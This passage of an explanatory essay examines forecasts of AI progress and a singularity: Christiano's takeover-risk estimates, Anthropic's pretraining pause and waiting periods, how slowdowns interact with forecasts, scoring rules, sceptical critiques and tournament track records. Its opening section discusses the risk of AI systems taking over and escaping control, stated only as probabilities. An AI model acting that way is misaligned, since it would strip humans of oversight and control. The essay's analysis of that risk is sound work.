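By November 2026, Christiano expected much faster progress. He gave superintelligence about a one in three chance of arriving within a year if there was no slowdown. He also told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover in that year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as possible. The 50% figure has no deadline, so it doesn't conflict with the one-year estimates.

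If an AI takeover within the year requires superintelligence, Christiano must put the risk of takeover given superintelligence at 30% or more (10% divided by one third). The figure would be above 30% because the one-in-three chance assumes no slowdown, so the overall chance of superintelligence is lower. The result is rough, since "more like 10% than 1%" could also describe a risk of 5%, which would halve it.

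Several of his reasons resemble the commenter's list. He told Patel that companies' ways of assessing risk are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong, and he thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He also worries that if a company slowed down for safety after inventing better training methods, a rival could steal them and race ahead. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's statement that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He therefore wants companies to stop improving those training methods until they have better security, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. He was speaking as a private citizen, and he admitted that few people share this view.

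In September 2026 the four AI models had put the chance of an AI catastrophe within 12 months at 0.01%, a thousandth of Christiano's figure. Some of the gap exists because AI could take over without killing a tenth of humanity, and because METR's report came out between the two forecasts, but these differences probably don't explain most of it.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. He objects to treating it as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. A probability estimate can account for those choices, as a forecast of road deaths accounts for how people will drive, but the estimate may also affect them. A prediction of an imminent singularity might lead governments to slow AI down, or investors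 and rival companies to speed it up.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower progress, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. In a single post, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast SAR in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and urge the industry to pause. If the industry does pause, SAR may arrive years after 2027 without showing that their forecast was wrong.

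*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which he called "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

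Delaying one company's training run by six weeks can delay dangerous AI by much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so much of the progress goes into the model when training starts. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because a six-week delay may erase much of a company's lead over its rivals while hardly changing when the technology arrives.

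Amodei also proposes that companies wait before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and he suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated how much such a wait would delay superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | What it delays | Median or modelled delay | Estimate by |
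|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | SAR | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
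| 60- to 90-day wait for each model | SAR | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each model | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

A wait delays superintelligence by more than its length because it applies to each new AI model in turn. The total delay is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

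Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but none of these measures would provide that much time. Lifland thinks even two years would not be enough. He wants many years of slower development, which he thinks would probably require an international agreement because China is behind the United States by much less time than that. Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

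### Will governments slow AI down?

The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. But a company that can't sell a model may still use it for research, so such a restriction might not delay a singularity. The panel's question also excluded restrictions imposed after release, such as the American government's suspension of foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, which came two days after the survey closed.

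A California bill more directly targets the speed of research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Analyzing SB 27* that, from April 2027, it would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers may spend on frontier AI research and make them wait before using new models for it. These forecasters have advised one of the bill's sponsors, so they are helping to shape a slowdown that their own forecast assumes will not happen.

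In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar reports that a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, gave a 19% chance that deliberate slowing by governments or companies would delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI by a year or more. Several forecasters thought a long delay would need government intervention, which would be more likely after an AI disaster. Adding the panel's delays to the AI Futures Project's dates made the median date seven to nine months later.

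That calculation treats a slowdown as equally likely whether AI is advancing fast or slowly. To see why this matters, imagine 100 futures, 60 of which would reach a singularity by some deadline if nobody slowed AI down. A slowdown happens in 20 of the 100. Among the futures where a slowdown affects a singularity that was on course, it stops the singularity from happening by the deadline in three quarters of them.

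| Chance of a slowdown if on course | Chance if not on course | P(S) by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 46.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 51% |
| 10% | 35% | 55.5% |

In the first row, alarming progress provokes a response, so slowdowns happen where they prevent the most singularities. A slowdown occurs in 18 of the 60 futures that are on course for a singularity, and a quarter of those 18 still reach one in time. Adding those 4.5 to the 42 without a slowdown gives 46.5. In the last row, AI moves too fast for governments to react. The Swift panel's forecasts give this possibility some support. Four forecasters gave government action a 25% to 30% chance of causing even one month's delay, while four others gave it 55% to 70%, and the more doubtful group tended to expect powerful AI sooner. Oscar, however, expects slowdowns to be more likely on longer timelines mainly because governments will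 have more time to pass laws.

The example also shows that "P(S) given no slowdown" has two senses. It can mean the share of all futures that would contain a singularity if nobody slowed AI down in any of them, which is 60 of 100. It can also mean the share among futures in which nobody in fact slows down, which in the first row is 42 of 80, or 52.5%. These 80 futures include fewer of the alarming cases because alarm led to action. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are probabilities in the first sense, so multiplying them by the chance of no slowdown is a mistake unless a slowdown is independent of whether there would be a singularity without one. Estimates of catastrophe have the same problem. Oscar points out that dangerous worlds are more likely to produce warnings that lead to a slowdown, so the worlds without one are somewhat safer than simply combining the estimates suggests.

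A high overall P(S) limits the chance a forecaster can give to an effective slowdown. Suppose she gives a singularity by 2030 a 60% chance, but only 10% if a major slowdown happens first. Even if she considers a singularity certain without a slowdown, she can give the slowdown at most a 44% chance, since 0.56 × 1 + 0.44 × 0.10 is about 0.60. If she instead gives a singularity an 80% chance without a slowdown, the chance of a slowdown must be about 29%. Someone who is confident of both a singularity by 2030 and strong government action before then must therefore believe that the action will not prevent the singularity.

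### Which date to plan for

Some campaigners for a pause argue that governments should treat the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving as their deadline for preventing disaster, because waiting for the median date would mean accepting an even chance of being too late. They borrow a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that if astronomers saw a 10% chance of aliens landing this year, humanity would be doing far more to prepare than it is doing about AI.

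Critics reply that the 10% may refer to the wrong event. Some popular forecasts of "AGI" require only that one system pass tests involving conversation, an exam and a video game, which would not make it dangerous. Even with a better definition, forecasters must multiply the chance of AGI by the chance that it would cause a catastrophe. If both are 10%, the risk is 1%. Repeated warnings also have a drawback, because someone who raises the alarm whenever the chance reaches 10% should expect nine alarms in ten to be false.

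The right probability threshold for acting depends on what a precaution costs and how much loss it would prevent, so neither 10% nor 50% suits every decision. A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss if a singularity arrives is worth taking once the chance exceeds 5%. If the same precaution would prevent a loss of only $1.5 million, the chance must exceed 67%. For cheap protection against an enormous loss, such as better security at AI companies, even the 10% date is too late. An expensive measure that is quick to introduce can wait for stronger evidence, but work on a safeguard that takes three years to build has to begin three years before the date it is meant for.

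A long pause is harder to judge because it would postpone medical and economic benefits. Another objection, raised in Patel's debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil, is that people still would not understand what was at stake if a pause came now. Such a pause might end without achieving much. But Oscar suggests that even a short pause might give people time to understand the danger and agree on a longer one.

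People choosing what to work on must also weigh early scenarios against late ones. The case for early scenarios is that they are probably more dangerous and that nobody can help with them later. The case for late ones is that research, training and legislation have time to pay off, as in Ord's argument for broad timelines. The chance of a slowdown strengthens this second case. In Oscar's example, accounting for slowdowns raises the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will not exist by the end of 2028 from 20% to 40%, which doubles the value of a project that helps only if the AI arrives later. To match a project that helps only if the AI arrives by the end of 2028, it previously had to do four times as much good in its own scenario (80/20), but now it needs to do only one and a half times as much (60/40).

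Mowshowitz thinks governments and large organisations need a plan that works if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and has a fallback if it arrives later. People can accept this without agreeing about P(S). Erdil thinks an early intelligence explosion is less likely than Kokotajlo does, but Patel reports that both thought civilisation needed a workable plan in either case. They also agreed that if a global treaty might be necessary, the United States should stop antagonising China, a step that would be useful under either estimate.

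## Can anyone tell whether such a probability is any good?

Kokotajlo and Erdil could support the same plan without settling whose estimate of an intelligence explosion was better, but other decisions depend on whether the chance is nearer 15% or 55%. People can check a weather forecaster's probabilities because she gives hundreds of them and learns each outcome within a day. A singularity will happen once at most, so any check on its probability has to be indirect.

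### Scoring forecasts

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other figures. Calibration alone is not enough. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. One forecaster gives rain a 30% chance every day. Another gives it 60% on five of the days, including all three wet ones, and 0% on the other five. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second is more useful.

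The *Brier score* reflects this difference. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

First forecaster: (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21

Second forecaster: (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² + 5 × 0²) / 10 = 0.12

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score also gives people a reason to be honest. A forecaster who believes 30% and says so can expect a score of 0.21, but if she says 10%, she can expect a worse score of 0.25.

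Suppose a forecaster gives a singularity by 2035 a 30% chance. Her Brier score will be 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, but neither result can show whether 30% was the right figure, because a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. One outcome is also only weak evidence for choosing between her forecast and a rival's 60%. The likelihood ratio is 2 in the rival's favour if the singularity happens, and 1.75 in hers if it doesn't.

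With many outcomes, it would be easy to tell which of the two forecasters was more accurate. If 20 unrelated events each have a 30% chance, ten or more of them will happen only about 5% of the time, compared with about 87% of the time if each has a 60% chance.

Even a long track record needs careful reading, because forecasters often choose their own questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) includes a proof that the choice of questions can affect a forecaster's score more than skill does. A forecaster whose average Brier score is 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8) should expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that probability exactly. Anyone protecting a good average would therefore avoid most questions as uncertain as whether a singularity will occur.

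### The sceptical case

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can justify the published probabilities of human extinction from AI. An insurer can justify an estimate of a driver's accident risk with the records of similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no such reference class. People have suggested animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as reference classes, but neither helps anyone judge whether developers can build superintelligence or will lose control of it.

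Forecasters who lack past cases could instead rely on a well-tested theory. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but they can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They can also use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable theory of technological progress and government. They call the forecasters' probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers" because, without past cases or a theory, forecasters have only their own judgement.

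These judgements vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a four-month contest held in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put the chance at 0.38%.

A forecaster's good record on other questions may not show that her estimate for a singularity can be trusted. If someone who had predicted elections well announced that aliens would land within a year, her record would convince nobody. For rare events, the record might not reveal even a large error. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability, but the second never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first had the better Brier score.

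That number is so large partly because the two forecasters in the calculation answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events outweighs the small difference between them. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, including some 800 about events with a true probability below 1%. Nobody has 800 settled questions about rare catastrophes either, so the objection still holds for forecasts of extinction. It is much weaker for a singularity when the competing estimates are 15% and 55%.

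Their other objections apply to a singularity too, though less completely. Davidson found reference classes for AGI, but he calls the arguments from them fairly weak. The growth equation is a theory of how research can accelerate, but economists have tested it only on growth of a few percent a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such figures, because a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine. Their essay recommends policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that the risk could also be high, and asked why the policies should not have to help in that case too. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, which is a principle about how to govern and gives no evidence about the size of the risk.

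### Probabilities without frequencies

Scott Alexander defends giving probabilities to events that can't be repeated in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Alexander, 2024). His simplest argument is that people need to say how likely things are. A space agency's experts might call it "very unlikely" that humans will reach Mars by 2050. They would say the same about Pluto and the Andromeda galaxy, though they consider these far less likely. Percentages convey the difference concisely, without leaving people to guess what "very" means.

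Critics complain that giving a precise number implies more knowledge than anyone has. Alexander answers that a probability describes how likely each outcome is, not how much evidence is behind the estimate, which people can ask about separately. Like Davidson's reviewer, he compares a coin known to be fair with one whose bias is unknown. Both have a 50% chance of landing heads, even though we know less about the second coin.

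If each coin lands heads once, the chance of heads on the next toss stays at 50% for the fair coin but rises to two thirds for the coin of unknown bias. The second figure comes from Laplace's rule, which assumes that every degree of bias was equally likely before the toss. A forecaster can therefore show how firmly she holds a probability by saying how far particular evidence would move it.

Alexander also points to Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. If the team gives a politician's impeachment a 17% chance, an oil trader who relies on that figure will do better in the long run than one who uses a random number. He thinks it makes sense to call such a number the chance of the event. This is his strongest argument for subjective probabilities in general, but it depends on a record with many outcomes, which forecasts of a singularity lack. He accepts that people should be less confident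 in probabilities about AI than in those about elections.

Alexander adds that someone who knows nothing should give AI destroying the world a 50% chance. This can't be a general rule, because that person would also have to give 50% each to AI making humanity rich and AI changing little, although at most one of the three can happen. Chugg and Masrani (2024) answer all five of his arguments in a podcast episode, *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, and stress the need to state assumptions openly. Here the hidden assumption is how to divide up the possibilities. Alexander's main point doesn't depend on the 50%, since he thinks people know a good deal, such as that most technologies do not destroy the world.

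Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Alexander less than the titles of their pieces suggest. They largely agree with him that nothing is wrong in principle with probabilities for unique events, but they object to using these particular ones to make policy.

Hickman (2024), who then worked for Metaculus, replied to them in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that probabilities let people track how opinion changes and hold forecasters to account. In mid-December 2021, when *Foreign Policy* wrote that Russia probably would not move on Ukraine, Metaculus forecasters gave an invasion a 34% chance. Their estimate rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

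One of her examples shows, apparently by accident, another advantage of numbers, which is that they can expose inconsistent beliefs. She imagines someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of a disruptive AI cyberattack at 1%, and who would raise the risk of catastrophe to one in a thousand if the attack happened. By the law of total probability, the original risk must have been at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the stated figure. If the person had called the risk "negligible" at first and "worrying" after an attack, nobody could have found the mistake.

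### Giving a range instead

A forecaster can give a range, such as "between 10% and 60%", instead of a single number or no estimate at all. The range shows that the forecaster has no good reason to choose 30% over 40%. Risk analysts call such ranges interval probabilities. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes them as statements about what an assessor believes, given what she knows, and suggests comparing them with familiar chances such as dice rolls.

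A range can also be enough to make a decision. If someone's range is 10% to 60%, the earlier $1 million precaution is worth taking against a $20 million loss, because the loss only has to be more than 5% likely. The same precaution isn't worth taking against a $1.5 million loss, which would have to be more than 67% likely.

The difficulty comes when the threshold lies inside the range. Suppose the precaution would prevent a $4 million loss, so it is worth taking above 25%. The range alone gives no answer, and different rules lead to different choices:

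| Rule | Decision | Single probability that gives the same decision |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare for the worst probability in the range | Take it | 60% |
| Minimise the greatest possible regret | Take it | 35% |
| Act only if every probability in the range supports acting | Do not take it | 10% |

For the second rule, someone who takes the precaution loses $0.6 million on average if 10% is right, because the precaution saves only $0.4 million. Someone who declines it forgoes $1.4 million on average if 60% is right. Taking it therefore risks less regret, and for a choice between two options like these, the rule always gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range. A person with a range still chooses a number, but does so through the decision rule, where other people may find the choice harder to see and criticise.

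Evidence can also make a range wider. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises 10% to 25% and 60% to 82%, so the range grows from 50 percentage points to 57. A range from 0% to 100% stays the same after any amount of inconclusive evidence.

Some writers doubt that even a range is possible. In 1921 Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but can't assign them probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies the idea to advanced AI and adds that people may be unable even to list the events. That is a good reason to keep some probability for outcomes nobody has described. But people who refuse to give a number must still act. Anyone who declines the $1 million precaution against a $20 million loss is acting as if the chance of the loss were below 5%, unless they have another reason to decline.

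### Forecasts of nearer milestones

The most direct substitute for checking the probability of a singularity is to check forecasts of AI progress whose dates have passed. The 2022 tournament brought together 169 people, 80 of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI or other dangers. Prizes encouraged them to persuade each other, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much in four months.

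By September 2025, the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the AI progress that happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
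| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. How strongly the table favours the experts depends on how the four outcomes are related. If they were independent, the likelihood ratio would be about 65. But faster progress in language models could have produced all four. If anyone who foresaw the Olympiad result would also have foreseen the others, the ratio would be only 3.7, the same as for the Olympiad alone.

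The Olympiad result also involved some luck. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their systems had solved five of the six problems, a score that Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* describes as an unofficial gold medal. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), those five happened to be no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. If one more problem had been hard, the systems might have missed the medal. But luck in one exam can't explain the other three surprises.

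The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. The experts were further off than the superforecasters on both questions. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules that extended the current trend or predicted no change. The no-change rule did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

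A later group did better on AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared 2025 results with forecasts from 421 people who mostly expected rapid progress.

| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (expert level = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
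| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Their test-score forecasts were fairly close, but even these optimists underestimated revenue by nearly half, and they overestimated public concern. Part of the revenue error arose because the first revenue figure was several months old when they saw it. A singularity includes large changes outside the laboratory, the kind of change they predicted worst.

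### Inconsistent answers about later dates

Forecasts for 2070 can already be tested for consistency. After the 2022 tournament, organisers asked participants for the chance of *transformative AI* by 2070. They defined it as the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year, and also asked for the chance of such growth by 2100. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports the median answers.

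| Group | By 2070, described as transformative AI | By 2100, described as growth |
|---|---|---|
| 78 superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| 58 experts of all kinds | 16% | 10% |
| 23 AI experts | 15% | 5% |

Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the probability for 2100 can't be lower. The AI experts' median fell anyway, which means some of them must have given inconsistent answers, perhaps because the words "transformative AI" made them imagine a different event. Their estimate changed threefold with the wording and fell for the later date, so its exact value deserves little weight.

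### Old surveys and the calendar

Older surveys offer a different check, because some of the dates in them have passed. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 when there would be *high-level machine intelligence*, defined as AI that can do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

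The forecast gave a 90% chance that no such AI would exist by 2022, and none did, so the result hardly counts against it. The result favors the respondents over someone who had given such AI a 50% chance by 2022, with a likelihood ratio of 1.8. It also favors someone who had called such AI impossible by then over the respondents, but only slightly, with a ratio of about 1.1.

The missed date should still have changed their later figures. If a single forecaster had given these medians, her chance for 2040 would have fallen from 50% to 0.40/0.90, or 44%, once 2022 had passed. If she spread the probability evenly between her stated dates, her median would have moved from 2040 to about 2044. This calculation ignores everything else people had learned about AI by then, which pointed to earlier dates.

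Müller and Bostrom also asked about something closer to a singularity. They asked how likely AI was to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty, of matching typical humans in them. The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty. Among the 29 of the 100 most cited AI researchers who replied, the medians were 5% and 50%. No one can check these forecasts against the date until people agree that AI has matched typical humans, because both periods start then.

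Only 31% of those invited to the survey replied, and the rate varied from 10% in a Greek professional association to 65% at conferences on general AI. Survey results can depend heavily on who replies. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting, 41% of those voting said it would take more than 50 years for machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen.

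The common claim that experts always expect human-level AI in about 20 years is based on a small set of predictions, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which gives the range as 15 to 25 years. A 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists fits the claim badly. Müller and Bostrom report that the largest group expected adult human-level intelligence to take more than 50 years, and almost none expected it within ten.

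Forecasters who keep putting AGI 20 years away can be rational. If AGI had a steady 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the median date would always be 20 years away. But the chance of going 60 years without AGI would be only 1 in 8. A long run of such forecasts is therefore moderate evidence that the yearly chance was lower than forecasters thought, at least in the early decades.

### Scoring forecasters on each other

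Tournament organisers wanted to reward careful answers to questions that nobody can settle for decades, so they used a method from *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). Organisers divide forecasters with good records into two separate groups, and each forecaster earns more the closer her answer is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to work hard and be accurate, her best strategy is to work out the truth herself.

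An example from that paper shows the circularity. Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. All three could do serious research and say 500 million. They would also win if they all searched the internet briefly and said 100 million, or did nothing and said zero. Once they share any of these answers, none of them gains by changing theirs alone.

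Karger and colleagues show that the problem disappears if everyone knows that at least one of the three always works hard and expects careful work to lead everyone to the same answer. The second condition is doubtful for AI. Suppose the true chance of an event is 20%, but both groups share a mistaken assumption and say 60%. Everyone in the majority gets a perfect score and a person who says 20% gets a poor one, because the scores measure agreement between the groups even when they share an error.

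In a test of the method, people rewarded for matching a panel of superforecasters did about as well as people rewarded for accuracy. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of the month. The organisers promised one group prizes for accuracy, another prizes for matching the panel, and a third prizes drawn at random. Their median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, on a scale where lower is better. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

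*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that these participants had an unusually strong reason to seek the truth, because they were predicting the answers of superforecasters, who were known to forecast better than they did. The superforecasters also had plenty of data on oil prices and COVID-19. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that extra effort brings anyone closer to the truth about extinction from AI. They add that the tournament has published its median forecasts, so participants in future tournaments can score well by copying them.

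Skill at predicting others' forecasts, which some people take as a sign of good judgement, may not reflect any insight into the risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of the tournament's superforecasters who best predicted others' forecasts put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The best predictors may have understood the opposing arguments better and still rejected them. But the pattern could also arise if everyone simply assumed that others think as they do. Someone near the middle of the group would then predict others well, and someone at 32% would predict them badly.

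### Why bets reveal so little

The price someone will pay for a bet on a singularity can understate the probability she gives it, although bets usually show what people believe because a false claim costs them money. Suppose a forecaster gives a singularity by 2035 a 60% chance, and a trader offers her a ticket that pays $100 if it happens. She would normally pay up to $60. But if she expects a singularity to make goods so abundant that a dollar will be worth a tenth as much to her, she will pay no more than about $13. At that price, she has a 60% chance of gaining $87, which would be worth $8.70 to her, and a 40% chance of losing $13, so the expected gain and loss are about equal. A trader who read her price as a probability would think she gave a singularity a 13% chance.

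If she expects the event to kill everyone, the ticket is worth nothing to her at any probability, since nobody will be left to collect. A sceptic could instead give her $100 now, and she would repay more if people are still alive in 2035. If she puts the chance of extinction at 60%, she should be willing to promise up to $250, ignoring interest. This arrangement is a loan, so the sceptic has to trust her to repay it after she has spent years expecting not to. She might also accept the same terms because she needs the money. Long-term interest rates are hard to interpret for similar reasons.

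Bets work better on nearer events that leave money and courts intact. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet that the winner could hope to collect, since a Metaculus question already specified how to judge the result. The reader who offered Alexander a bet on knowledge workers' jobs also chose a consequence both could expect to see. Such bets test a forecaster's views about developments leading up to a singularity, so they have the same limits as any other short-run record.

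### Does success on near questions carry over?

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. The groups' average scores were so similar, and the questions so few, that the tournament could easily have missed a real connection, so this result does not prove that skill at short-run forecasting fails to extend to long-run forecasting. But nobody can yet claim that the better short-run forecasters support either side.

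Among the 421 forecasters of 2025, those who expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030 were also about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests one reason by comparing Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil, which is that people can predict the same AI test scores but disagree about how much those scores reveal about progress towards AI that can replace workers. The actual scores then can't show who is right.

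Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the wider dispute more to views about history than to technical facts. They find that people disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technology as a whole keeps accelerating or levels off. A forecaster could correctly predict every test score for the next two years and still be wrong about whether technology keeps accelerating.

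A good short-run record still deserves some extra weight. Suppose the forecaster with the best record gives a singularity a 60% chance and an average forecaster gives it 20%. Suppose also that the first forecaster deserves 80% of the weight if her skill carries over to this question, and half if it doesn't. Someone who thinks these equally likely should give her 65% of the weight. The combined estimate is then 0.65 × 60% + 0.35 × 20%, or 46%, compared with 40% if both forecasters were weighted equally.

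Questions that will be settled soon are most useful when people with rival views would answer them differently. The speed-up implied by METR's report had less than a 4% chance under the AI Futures Model, so the report was evidence against the model's design as well as for earlier dates. People who expect a singularity and people who don't should therefore look for measurable events whose likelihood they strongly disagree about, and write down both probabilities in advance.

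The tournament already contains one such question, due in 2030, on whether Nick Bostrom, who helped run the 2012 survey, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts, of whom only five answered, gave it 9%. If he affirms it, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour, and if he does not, it will be 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09, in the superforecasters' favour.
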